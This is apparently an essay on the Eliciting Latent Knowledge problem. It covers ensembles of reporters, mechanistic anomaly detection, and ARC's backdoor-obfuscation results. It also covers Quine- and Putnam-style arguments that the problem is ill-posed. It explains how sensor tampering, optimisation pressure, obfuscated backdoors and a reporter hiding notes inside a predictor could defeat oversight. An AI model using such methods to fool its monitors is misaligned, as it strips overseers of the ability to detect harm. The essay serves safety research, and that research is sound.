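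Manski prefers to minimise the maximum regret. The regret of an act is how much worse its result is than the best available in the same circumstances. With reports of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40, accepting has a maximum regret of 37 (40 minus 3) and rejecting has a maximum regret of 3.95 (4.95 minus 1), so the owner would also reject the plan under this rule. But the rule is more permissive than requiring unanimity. If the highest report were 0.08 instead of 0.40, the maximum regret from accepting would be 3.4, less than the 3.95 from rejecting, and the owner would accept the plan despite one translator's objection. Given her costs, she would accept whenever the average of the lowest and highest reports is below her threshold.

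Minimising regret can also lead to a mixture of actions. Manski describes a planner who assigns some patients to one treatment and the rest to another, to avoid a single large mistake. By the same reasoning, if the owner had a hundred similar vaults and received the reports 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40, she would run the plan in about ten of them. This makes sense when losses add up across vaults, but is less attractive when succeeding at one vault could give a hostile AI control of all the others.

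Averaging the reports is simpler, but it requires a weight for each translator. With equal weights, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40 average about 0.15, and the owner rejects the plan. If seventeen more translators each report 0.01, the average falls to about 0.03 and she accepts it. Quine's proxy functions could supply any number of such duplicates. The weights are also hard to interpret if translation is indeterminate, because no translator then has a probability of being the right one. Requiring unanimity avoids both problems, since duplicates don't affect it and it needs no weights.

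### One objection is enough

Christiano and colleagues propose something very close to a unanimity rule for a case where someone hands them a powerful AI and gives them unrealistically little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different data, architectures and penalties, and treat a plan as a problem if any reporter indicated tampering.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards is most likely behaving like a human simulator, which fails by reporting that everything is fine. When reporters disagree, the owner should therefore believe the one that reports something alarming that a human viewer wouldn't have reported, even if it is outnumbered. They add that this argument fails if anyone trains a reporter to say alarming things, or to differ from the others just for variety, because its objections would then no longer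 be evidence of anything.

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) studied the same rule in a setting where they could prove that it works. Their program learns to translate English phrases into a formal language for querying a database. It answers only if every mapping from words to symbols that fits the training examples gives the same output. Otherwise it outputs "don't know".

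In their running example, the program sees translations of three phrases:

| Phrase | Symbols |
|---|---|
| "area of Iowa" | *area*, *IA* |
| "cities in Iowa" | *city*, *IA* |
| "cities in Ohio" | *city*, *OH* |

The examples show that "Iowa" means *IA* and "Ohio" means *OH*, but not whether *area* comes from the word "area" or "of", or whether *city* comes from "cities" or "in". With two possibilities for each, four mappings fit the data. All four translate the new phrase "area of Ohio" as *area*, *OH*. They disagree about "area in Ohio", so the program doesn't translate it. The agreement on "area of Ohio" is a small, harmless case of what Quine described, in which rival translation manuals divide up a phrase differently but translate the whole phrase the same way.

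Khani and colleagues proved that the program is always right when it answers, as long as the true mapping is among its candidates. No program with the same candidates could safely answer more often, because this one declines only when at least two outputs remain possible. On a standard set of questions about American geography, the program produced complete translations for 59% and made no mistakes, even though the data violated some of their assumptions.

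### Which translators belong in the set

The guarantee depends on the true mapping being among the candidates, and the owner similarly needs **T** to contain an honest translator. If it does, including a human simulator as well makes her no less safe, because adding a translator can block a plan but can never get one approved. When a thief carries out a perfect theft, the human simulator might report 0.01 and the honest translator 0.95, so the owner rejects the plan. The human simulator may also object to some sound plans that look odd on camera, which costs her a little money.

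Now suppose that **T** contains no honest translator. Three human simulators, each trained to imitate a different viewer, might report 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 for the same theft. They are decision-equivalent, and all three lead to accepting a plan whose expected cost is really 95. Adding a hundred more human simulators would not help, because their agreement shows only that the theft would fool all the viewers they imitate.

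Different reporters can give the honest translation for different plans. Three reporters could each miss some kinds of tampering and still protect the owner, as long as, for each bad plan, at least one of them meets ARC's success condition and reports the tampering that the predictor unambiguously knows about. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their ensemble. They aren't sure that this is much easier than building one good reporter, but it lets researchers try many methods without worrying that one of them has a hidden bias towards the human simulator.

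If the owner admits every reporter that fits the training data, she will never accept a new plan, because one such reporter reports tampering for every plan outside the training set. Christiano and colleagues mention an even sillier reporter, which answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana". They expect ordinary techniques for keeping a model simple to eliminate reporters like this. They are probably right about the silliest ones, but the owner would then be relying on a preference for simplicity, which might also eliminate an honest translator if the predictor is complicated enough.

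Mistakes in the training labels make the choice harder, because the human simulator copies them and the honest translator doesn't. An owner who requires a perfect match will admit the simulator and reject the translator, so she has to tolerate some mismatches. Khani and colleagues found that as they allowed for more labelling mistakes, more mappings became candidates and the program could answer fewer questions. In a simplified version of their method, allowing any mismatch admitted so many mappings that there was no question on which they all agreed.

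Manski calls this dilemma the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Stronger assumptions lead to more definite conclusions but make those conclusions less credible. If an owner imposes strict constraints on **T**, she will get clear recommendations, but the set may not contain an honest translator. With looser constraints, she can be more confident that it does, but the translators will rarely all approve a plan.

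Several weak constraints can together narrow the possibilities much more than any one of them does alone. In one of Manski's examples, data from three doctors place a treatment's survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the least precise of the three ranges. Similarly, several weak tests of a reporter might together exclude most of the contrived reporters, as long as the honest translator passes every test.

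Researchers could skip this work and use whatever reporters they happen to have trained, but that would be harder to defend than a similar practice in climate science. Manski describes how climate scientists have several dozen models and no agreed way to rank them, so their joint studies usually include every team that wants to take part, an arrangement known as "model democracy". Those teams are all at least trying to model the real climate, whereas a reporter trained to match human labels may learn to imitate a human, since that also matches the labels.

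Manski also concedes that decision theory assumes the decision maker can list every possibility in advance. It gives no guidance on possibilities that nobody has thought of. If a predictor represents the world in an alien enough way, it might be that no existing training method would produce the honest translator, which would then be missing from **T** without anyone noticing.

The pragmatic reply therefore removes the need to identify the one correct translation, but the owner still has to choose the set **T**. This is easier, because she can include many wrong translators and never has to find out which ones are honest. But she still needs some reason to think that **T** contains an honest translator, and the translators' agreement with one another can't provide it.

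### Searching through a million plans

Requiring unanimous approval from many reporters causes false alarms. If each reporter independently objects to 2% of sound plans, ten reporters will all approve about 82% of them, and a hundred will all approve about 13%. This matters less if the vault's AI can search through many plans, because the owner needs only one that is good enough. Out of a thousand sound plans, a hundred reporters would all approve about 130.

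A search has the opposite effect on the errors that endanger her. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 involves tampering that no member of **T** detects. The risk would be negligible if she picked one plan at random, but a search over a million plans would include about 100 of these.

The danger then depends on how well those plans score. If they score no better than other plans, the risk remains about one in 10,000. But the search ranks plans by how good their predicted footage looks, and a picture in front of the lens can be made to look arbitrarily good. Suppose that all 100 of these plans get a perfect score, but only 20 sound plans do, because real burglars are so hard to stop. A plan picked from the top scorers then has a 100/120, or 83%, chance of fooling everyone. Every translator might report a 1% chance of tampering, which implies an expected loss of 1, but the actual expected loss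 is about 83. The same thing happened with the Carmichael numbers.

The owner could search fewer plans. If one plan in 10,000 fools every translator and any such plan would win the search, she has about a 1% chance of ending up with one if she searches 100 plans and almost a 10% chance if she searches 1,000. Given her costs, she could trust the winner if she searched fewer than about 490 plans. But a small search will rarely find any of the 20 excellent sound plans, so she will usually have to settle for a more ordinary one.

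She could also add a reporter to **T**. Suppose the new reporter detects 99 of the 100 bad plans that fooled all the others and approves all 20 excellent sound plans. One bad plan is then left among 21 top scorers. The chance of picking it is 1/21, which is exactly 5/105, so even after this large improvement, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. Such a reporter would also be hard to find, because reporters trained on the same labels will tend to miss the same things.

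## Asking whether the usual cause is at work

The owner may never get an honest translator, however many reporters she trains. In late 2022 Paul Christiano of ARC described a way to do without one, which he called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would work out why the predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond, then check whether the same cause is at work in a new case. The ELK report had already identified the underlying idea, examining why footage is consistent, as its most promising, and within a year ARC was working almost entirely on it.

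### From trusted cases to a new one

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the method, which has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find the explanation, π, of why the predictor's computation so regularly produces pictures of a diamond in those cases.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, check whether π explains that forecast too.

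The explanation in the second step must cover several features of the predicted footage: millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. Christiano wants to explain these features by the network's weights and inputs, rather than by the fact that training rewarded the predictor for matching real footage, which has the same features. His reason is that the weights and inputs determine what the network does, regardless of how it came to have those weights. The explanation will differ between predictors. One might have lasting objects built into its model, while another might simulate light bouncing off atoms, so that lasting objects are a complicated consequence of its physics. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that such a simulation keeps diamonds in place, and would accept a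 weaker, heuristic argument.

In the general version, *f* is a function that takes an input *x* and returns a number. It combines the AI model with some property of its output, so *f*(*x*) could be 1 if the model predicts a diamond on the screen and 0 if it doesn't. *D* is the trusted set, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over *D*. For a new input *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and E[*f*] comes from the causes that make *f* vary within *D* and how much from new causes.

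Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. Strange activity in the vault makes the input unusual, but the diamond may still appear on the screen for the usual reason, which is that it is in the vault. If a thief covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond, the input can look ordinary even though the diamond appears on the screen for a different reason.

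Nobody has to match the predictor's states to English words, or even understand π. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language. These explanations may be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable, because they are meant for an algorithm to use. People need human concepts only to recognise a picture of a diamond and to vouch for the trusted cases.

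### A definition of not stealing

Suppose a robber does something in the vault, and afterwards the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason. Christiano suggests that we could define that action as "not stealing the diamond". He adds that "we ultimately don't care about the semantics", because what matters is whether people who appear safe really are.

The definition doesn't quite match ordinary English. If a swindler forges the deeds to the vault, the diamond stays where it was and the cameras film it for the usual reason, but its owner has still lost it. Christiano can reasonably reply that she should protect her ownership by watching something else, such as the land registry. But then his remark about semantics excuses a mismatch between the definition and ordinary English only when nothing the owner values depends on it, and this mismatch concerns her ownership, which she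 does value.

The definition does better on a case that seems designed to defeat it. A robber takes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a replica that matches it atom for atom, so no test of the stone would reveal the swap. The cameras are working, and the light they record bounced off real carbon atoms. Christiano argues that the normal explanation still fails. A diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms sit in a deep energy well, so small jolts can't dislodge them. This time there was an enormous jolt, and the arrangement survived only because somebody engineered it to.

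The owner therefore gets her alarm without deciding what makes a diamond the same diamond, but only if the predictor's computation reflects the swap. A predictor that forecasts each frame by copying the last one would process the robbery exactly as it processes a quiet night, so the method would detect nothing unusual.

The ELK report's slow thief, who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time, is a harder case. Suppose he works steadily and takes ten years to replace the whole stone. He replaces about 0.03% of it each day, so the normal explanation accounts for more than 99.9% of what the camera shows the next morning, but for none of what it shows after ten years. The answer therefore depends on the period the owner asks about and on how large a departure she tolerates, and nothing in the predictor's computation determines either choice.

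### What makes two explanations the same

Those choices suggest that something like Quine's problem recurs here. Researchers need a standard for what counts as the same explanation before they can ask whether it applies, and they may have more than one standard to choose from.

Christiano's procedure for comparing explanations shows what depends on the choice. He allows for the possibility that a little tampering slipped into the trusted set and has therefore become part of π. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for these reasons:

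| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.9% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.1% |

The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but she is confident that the bad ones account for less than a small share ε of the trusted cases, say 0.5%. She calls a set of reasons plausibly good if it covers at least 99.5% of those cases. On a new night, she rejects the plan if she can find a plausibly good set that doesn't explain the footage. If the cause is tampering, she can find one, because the first two reasons cover 99.9% of the trusted cases and don't explain the footage. If the cause is a lock, she can't, because leaving out locks would lower the coverage to 90.1%.

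Suppose a researcher divides the second reason into 33 kinds of lock, each responsible for 0.3% of the cases. The owner can leave out any one kind and still cover 99.7%, so she will reject every plan that relies on a lock. She could fix this example by lowering ε to 0.2%. But ε has to stay above the share of tampering, so no choice of ε will work if the researcher divides the locks into kinds rarer than 0.1%. Christiano gives a more extreme version, in which a billion types of object permanence each explain a billionth of the pattern. He also suggests asking the AI for plans that rely on the normal mixture of reasons.

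Too coarse a division is more dangerous. If π amounts to "light reaches the sensor from something that looks like a diamond", it also covers a photograph of one, so the choice of division changes which nights set off the alarm. Quine's linguist also had to divide things up before matching them, but different ways of dividing up "gavagai" could leave the translation of the whole sentence unchanged.

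Researchers have not agreed on how to divide a network into mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that anomaly detection requires confidence about what counts as a single mechanism, and that current methods identify which internal features are active but not which mechanisms are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of neuron populations, and dynamics as candidate objects of study, and finds no general logic for moving from results about these objects to formal claims about mechanisms.

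One can also choose a workable standard and apply it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how far a network's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. The method flags a new input that shares little of this dependence with the trusted examples.

This indeterminacy is less of a problem than the one Quine described. Both sides of the comparison are computations in the same network, so nobody has to match an alien concept to a human one. The owner can also test a division by counting its false alarms and checking whether it flags tampering she has planted. If two divisions flag the same plans, she has no reason to care which is right. She still has to choose one, and the tampering she plants may not resemble the tampering a search would find.

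### A new defence looks like a new trick

Even with an agreed standard, the method may flag a harmless cause because it is new. If nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, the diamond always appeared safe because nobody touched it. When the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond appears safe for a different reason, and the method may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano calls this a case of anomaly detection working too well. The same difficulty arose with Bob's brain implant, but Christiano proposes a repair for this case.

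The repair needs a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI defends the diamond, the diamond stays safe and causes both the picture and the plate's reading. When a robber tampers with the sensors, he affects each one separately, so the two readings don't come from a safe diamond. The owner can therefore trace the causes of both readings back to the point where they first meet.

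To do this, the owner again considers every partial explanation that covers nearly all the agreement between the sensors in the trusted cases. Among those that also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new night, she looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the readings. If the AI defended the diamond, any such explanation must include the step from the defence to the safe diamond, and the safe diamond already explains why the sensors agree. If a robber tampered, an explanation can include his effects on the camera and on the plate but leave out that one person caused both. The agreement then goes unexplained, and she rejects the plan.

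The repair seems to lose some of what the original definition achieved. A replica of the right weight also produces both the picture and the reading on the plate, so the two still share the cause "something like a diamond is on the pedestal", just as they do on an ordinary night. More sensors might distinguish the two cases, and Christiano expects the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships. ARC put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

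### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

All of this assumes that somebody can detect a difference between two mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines that assumption using the Fermat test, which both prime numbers and Carmichael numbers pass.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, take any number *a* that shares no factor with 561. Fermat's little theorem states that if *p* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. So:

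- *a*² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Since 560 = 2 × 280, so does *a*⁵⁶⁰.
- *a*¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Since 560 = 10 × 56, so does *a*⁵⁶⁰.
- *a*¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Since 560 = 16 × 35, so does *a*⁵⁶⁰.

Therefore *a*⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561. The test checks only this last divisibility, so 561 passes. In general, a composite number *n* passes in this way if it has no repeated prime factors and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*.

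The prime number 563 meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is 563 itself and 562 divides 562. With 561, three separate divisions happen to leave no remainder. The test gives the same result for both numbers, but for different reasons.

Mathematicians can tell them apart with a better test, known as Rabin–Miller. It starts with a power that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number being tested, then repeatedly halves the exponent. For 561 and *a* = 2, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² also leaves a remainder of 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is composite.

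Christiano asks us to imagine having the Fermat test without a stronger one, as people did until the 1970s. He sees no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the stronger tests. By analogy, a predictor might forecast smiling faces both when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the cameras, yet contain nothing that an efficient procedure could use to tell the two cases apart.

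A large number is either prime or not, whichever translation manual we choose, but someone who has only the Fermat test may be unable to find out which in a reasonable time. This threat to ELK is therefore separate from Quine's, and arguing that the question is clear doesn't remove it. It affects reporters as much as anomaly detectors. If no efficient procedure detects tampering, gradient descent can't find a reporter that does, however much the trainers reward honesty, and the owner's set of translators would contain no honest one.

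### "It didn't know"

One could reply that such a predictor doesn't know about the tampering. The ELK report's success condition forbids only answers that the model unambiguously knows are worse, so a reporter that called the diamond safe would pass.

Christiano refuses to excuse the failure in this way because, whatever we call it, an AI would still have carried out a competent and creative plan that disempowered humanity. If knowledge were clearly defined, he could imagine counting some disasters as honest mistakes, such as an AI starting a nuclear war in the way an equally competent person might. While the word remains vague, he thinks the excuse makes it too easy to blame every failure on the part that nobody understands. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on the pragmatic reply, because a reporter can meet ARC's condition while the owner still loses her diamond.

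At the time, he thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, and he found it odd to think that hidden structure could affect what a computation does without being detectable. But the claim would cover every possible computation, including those of number theory, and few claims that sweeping turn out to be true. It is also hard to look for counterexamples before anyone has defined "distinct mechanisms."

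He listed some fallbacks in case the claim is false. The owner could install so many sensors that fooling them all would be harder than guarding the diamond. She could make them robust enough that nobody could fool them by accident, and hope that any part of the AI that tries to fool them can recognise that it is doing so. Or researchers could work out what it takes for an AI to know what is going on, and check that theirs does.

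### Hidden exceptions

ARC's next major result concerned backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
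3. The attacker builds a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on almost all other inputs.
4. A defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the whole function, and with unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of that kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins almost every time if the share of inputs on which the two functions differ is far smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

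With limited time, the defender can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that kind from examples. Decision trees, which check the input's bits one at a time, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. An exception for one rare input has to come at the end of a long series of checks. If the tree checked 30 bits before reaching its answer, only about one random input in a billion would have followed the same path, so the defender rejects the input. This is a small working example of anomaly detection by mechanism, since the defender looks only at how the tree reached its answer.

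For general programs, by contrast, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. This doesn't quite refute the claim that distinct mechanisms are distinguishable. Comparing the input with the trigger is an efficient test, but nobody can efficiently find that test by reading the scrambled program. Ordinary networks are trained without an attacker trying to hide something, so the theorem doesn't show that they contain exceptions like this. It does show that no efficient method can find such exceptions in every finished network.

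The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) response is a plan to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the network's weights, before anything can obscure it. ARC researcher Mike Winer describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

### Explanations that predict

Since 2025 ARC has focused on what makes an explanation good. *Competing with sampling* proposes a practical standard called the matching sampling principle. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time, on average over a range of related questions. If there were only one question, the explanation could just contain its answer.

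The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this term, but it means roughly that the algorithm may never assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred that somebody tries, while the only explanation available implies an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it received an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This restriction suits the vault, because the owner can't extrapolate from good behaviour on the trusted cases.

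This standard, like Quine's standards for a translation manual, depends on how well an explanation works, and several explanations can meet it. But it doesn't determine how to divide an explanation into parts. An explanation could predict perfectly how often a diamond appears on the screen and still group diamonds and photographs of diamonds together.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a related conjecture about whether evidence of structure always exists. Under this conjecture, every network with a certain unlikely property has a short piece of advice that an efficient algorithm can check, but 99% of random networks have no such advice. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

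ARC has proved that explanation can beat sampling in a simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for basic networks with random weights. The algorithm uses summary statistics of each layer, such as means and covariances, to calculate those of the next, without ever running an input through the network. For a network of fixed depth and sufficiently large width *n*, it reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. In tests on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It did especially well on rare events. With computing power equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%.

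Rare events matter to the owner because a sample may contain no successful tampering. But Wu and colleagues study random networks, which have learned nothing, and leave trained networks as an open problem. Their method also estimates how often something happens across all inputs, while the owner wants to know why it happened on a particular input.

ARC has made much less progress on that second question. *Competing with sampling* still gives anomaly detection a role, in which training would penalise an AI whenever its behaviour looks catastrophic or looks fine for an unusual reason. Winer lists this as optional. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't spell out how it would work, and that it has mostly been set aside for now, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Other groups have built detectors without this theory,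 and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports good results on some tasks.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations will help trainers reward an AI according to the causes of what they observe. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

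## The argument that the problem is ill-posed

Anyone who trains a reporter or searches a network for explanations assumes that there is something definite to find, but sceptics doubt this. Mathematicians, following Jacques Hadamard, call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes little when the data change little. ELK might fail this test because several incompatible answers are right, because almost any consistent answer is right, or because the AI has no beliefs for an answer to describe.

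### Too many right answers

The argument from indeterminacy has three premises:

1. Eliciting what an AI knows means translating its internal state into a human language.
2. No translation of that state is uniquely correct.
3. A problem without a uniquely correct answer is ill-posed.

It follows that ELK is ill-posed. Quine held the second premise about human languages and accepted something close to the conclusion about people. Suppose a translator could credit a foreigner with either of two theories that fit all possible data. Quine described which theory the foreigner really believes as "a question whose very significance I would put in doubt" (quoted by Darmstadter).

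Darmstadter shows that indeterminacy of translation conflicts with the ordinary idea of belief. Suppose one manual translates a sentence S as A, which is true, and another translates it as B, which is false. If A and B are both correct translations of S, then believing S is the same as believing A and the same as believing B, so one belief is both true and false. A critic could take this as a refutation of indeterminacy, but Quine took it to show that the ordinary idea of belief is mistaken.

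*ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) accepts the premise that elicitation is translation. Demski pictures each agent as developing a private language for its own sensor readings. People can still communicate because they also have words that transfer easily from one observer to another, such as "west" in place of "left". Demski thinks a central unsolved puzzle in ELK is what makes one translation between private languages better than another.

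An AI that has learned English from human text seems to need less translating. Darmstadter thought that questions about what a foreigner really believes become significant once there are many bilinguals, because a translator with a deviant translation manual will mispredict what bilinguals do. But these errors appear only when the translator combines what a bilingual says in one language with what they say in the other. If the part of a network that handles English interacts little with the part that predicts video footage, the network is more like two monolingual speakers than one bilingual.

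According to the pragmatic reply, a problem can lack a uniquely correct answer without being ill-posed. Someone who asks for a prime factor of 91 can accept either 7 or 13. Even problems that are ill-posed in Hadamard's sense can have useful solutions. A CT scanner measures how strongly a patient's body absorbs X-rays along a limited number of lines, and many images would fit the measurements. The software picks one by adding assumptions, such as that neighbouring points are usually alike. The doctor doesn't need to know which image is correct if all the reasonable ones show the tumour. Similarly, the owner of the vault can act when her translators are decision-equivalent.

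The sceptic can repair the argument by saying that a problem is ill-posed if its right answers conflict about what we need to decide. This premise is much harder to deny, but the argument then also needs a stronger second premise, that equally correct translations conflict over whether somebody hung a photograph in front of the lens. The narrow reply is to resist this second premise, because Quine's arguments give little reason to expect conflict over a question like that, and narrow elicitation involves only such questions.

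So both replies are needed. With only the pragmatic reply, a reporter that always denied tampering might be as correct as any other. A harmless disagreement about whether somebody standing in a doorway is in the room could still make the problem ill-posed if we had only the narrow reply. Even together, the replies don't show that anyone can solve the problem. Whether a Carmichael number is prime has a definite answer, for example, but people who had only the Fermat test could not easily find it.

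### Almost any answer can be true

The argument from cheap truth goes back to Hilary Putnam, the philosopher behind the example of the two kinds of "water". In the late 1970s he attacked the idea that a theory could pass every test that anyone could ever devise and still be false. His model-theoretic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take an ideal theory that is consistent and passes every test. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, any consistent theory in standard logic has a model, meaning a collection of objects, with relations among them, in which every sentence of the theory is true.
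2. If the theory allows for infinitely many things, another theorem lets us choose a model with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
3. Pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world.
4. Let each name stand for the partner of the object it named in the model, and let each predicate be true of the partners of the objects it was true of.
5. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

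Anyone who thinks the ideal theory might still be false has to explain why this interpretation is the wrong one, and Putnam thought nobody could. A proxy function uses a similar swap but preserves the existing answers, while Putnam's method starts from whatever answers we would like to be true and finds objects that make them true.

The argument also works on a neural network. Suppose that after a perfect theft the human simulator reports that the diamond is on the pedestal and that nobody has tampered with the camera. Let "the diamond" stand for unit 12 of the predictor's network, "the pedestal" for unit 40 and "the camera" for unit 7. Logicians treat a relation as a set of pairs, so let "is on" stand for the set whose only member is the pair of unit 12 and unit 40, and let "tampered with" stand for the empty set. Both reports are now true, whatever the units were doing. The network can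 be finite because answers about a vault need only a few objects.

The sceptic can now argue:

1. A reporter translates correctly if some interpretation of the predictor's state makes its answers true.
2. Some interpretation makes almost any consistent set of answers true.
3. So almost any consistent reporter translates correctly, including the human simulator.
4. A problem that almost any consistent reporter solves is ill-posed.

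Ordinary training could have the same effect as adopting the first premise, even though nobody would adopt it on purpose. Trainers reward a reporter for matching their labels, and the predictor can't correct a misreading as a native speaker could. A reporter might therefore predict what its trainers would say about a case, then construct a dictionary for that case that gives the predictor's state the same meaning. This would count as translation in the logician's thin sense, even though the reporter would still report to the owner that the stolen diamond was safe.

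The natural reply is to deny the first premise and accept only interpretations that meet further constraints, such as causal ones. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes two such constraints. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with in the world. For example, neurons that fire when an edge is in view represent an edge. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on how the system then uses it.

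Chalmers cites an experiment that bears on both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could identify which squares held black tiles. When the researchers changed the activity pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves consistent with a white tile there. An interpretation that assigned the square to an arbitrary unit would almost certainly fail this test.

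Simplicity is another constraint. Putnam's method defines "is on" by listing pairs, so every new case may need a new list. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied a statistical version of this problem. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of survey experiments. They tested whether a single number *z* for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, would predict its answers.

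If *z* may relate to the answers in any way whatever, it always can. The first digit of *z* could record the first answer, the second digit the second answer, and so on. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple relations. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they required that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and αⱼ and βⱼ are fixed for each decision. As *z* rises, the chance of a yes can only go steadily up or steadily down, so storing answers in the digits no longer works. With this restriction the hypothesis could fail, and it did much worse for weaker models. For the most capable ones, Smolin and Wilder could estimate *z* from some of the answers and then rank cases correctly on the others roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Replacing *z* with a pair of numbers brought no detectable improvement.

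### Reinterpreting the constraints

Putnam replied that adding a causal constraint just adds more theory. "A name stands for whatever causes people to use it" is one more sentence, he said, and his method can make it true along with the rest of the theory by reinterpreting "causes".

David Lewis replied in 1984 that Putnam's argument misunderstands what a constraint is. On his view, the constraint requires names to refer to their causes, and a strange interpretation doesn't meet it just by making a sentence about causes true. Putnam's defenders can still ask what ties Lewis's own word "causes" to causation. But researchers can change a number in a network and run it again without answering that question. The owner, like Quine, can take her own language at face value while she tests a translation of something else. Even if Putnam's argument refutes realism, it doesn't show that every reporter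 is correct.

A practical version of his rejoinder is harder to dismiss, because a reporter may satisfy a constraint in a way its designers never intended. Demski considers requiring reporters to handle suppositions. Asked to suppose that the diamond is gone, a reporter would have to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if the diamond were gone. The reporter would then answer further questions by reading the modified predictor, without being told what the supposition was. This seems to force the reporter to use the predictor's own concepts, but Demski found a way for it to cheat. The reporter can reserve part of the predictor for notes to itself, write "the diamond is gone" there, read the note later, and answer as a person making the same supposition would.

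Demski points out that such a reporter would always read from the same place, which might make it detectable, but he leaves open whether trainers could use this. Demanding a stricter causal match can also exclude honest reporters. A predictor may infer a thief from wet footprints, so changing its representation of the footprints also changes its representation of the thief. But mopping up the footprints in the actual vault doesn't affect the thief. Demski concludes that causal relationships inside a reasoning system need not match those in the world it reasons about.

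### No beliefs to report

The third argument would apply even if translation were perfectly determinate:

1. An AI has latent knowledge only if it has beliefs.
2. An internal state is a belief only if it meets certain standards.
3. The AI may have no state that meets them.

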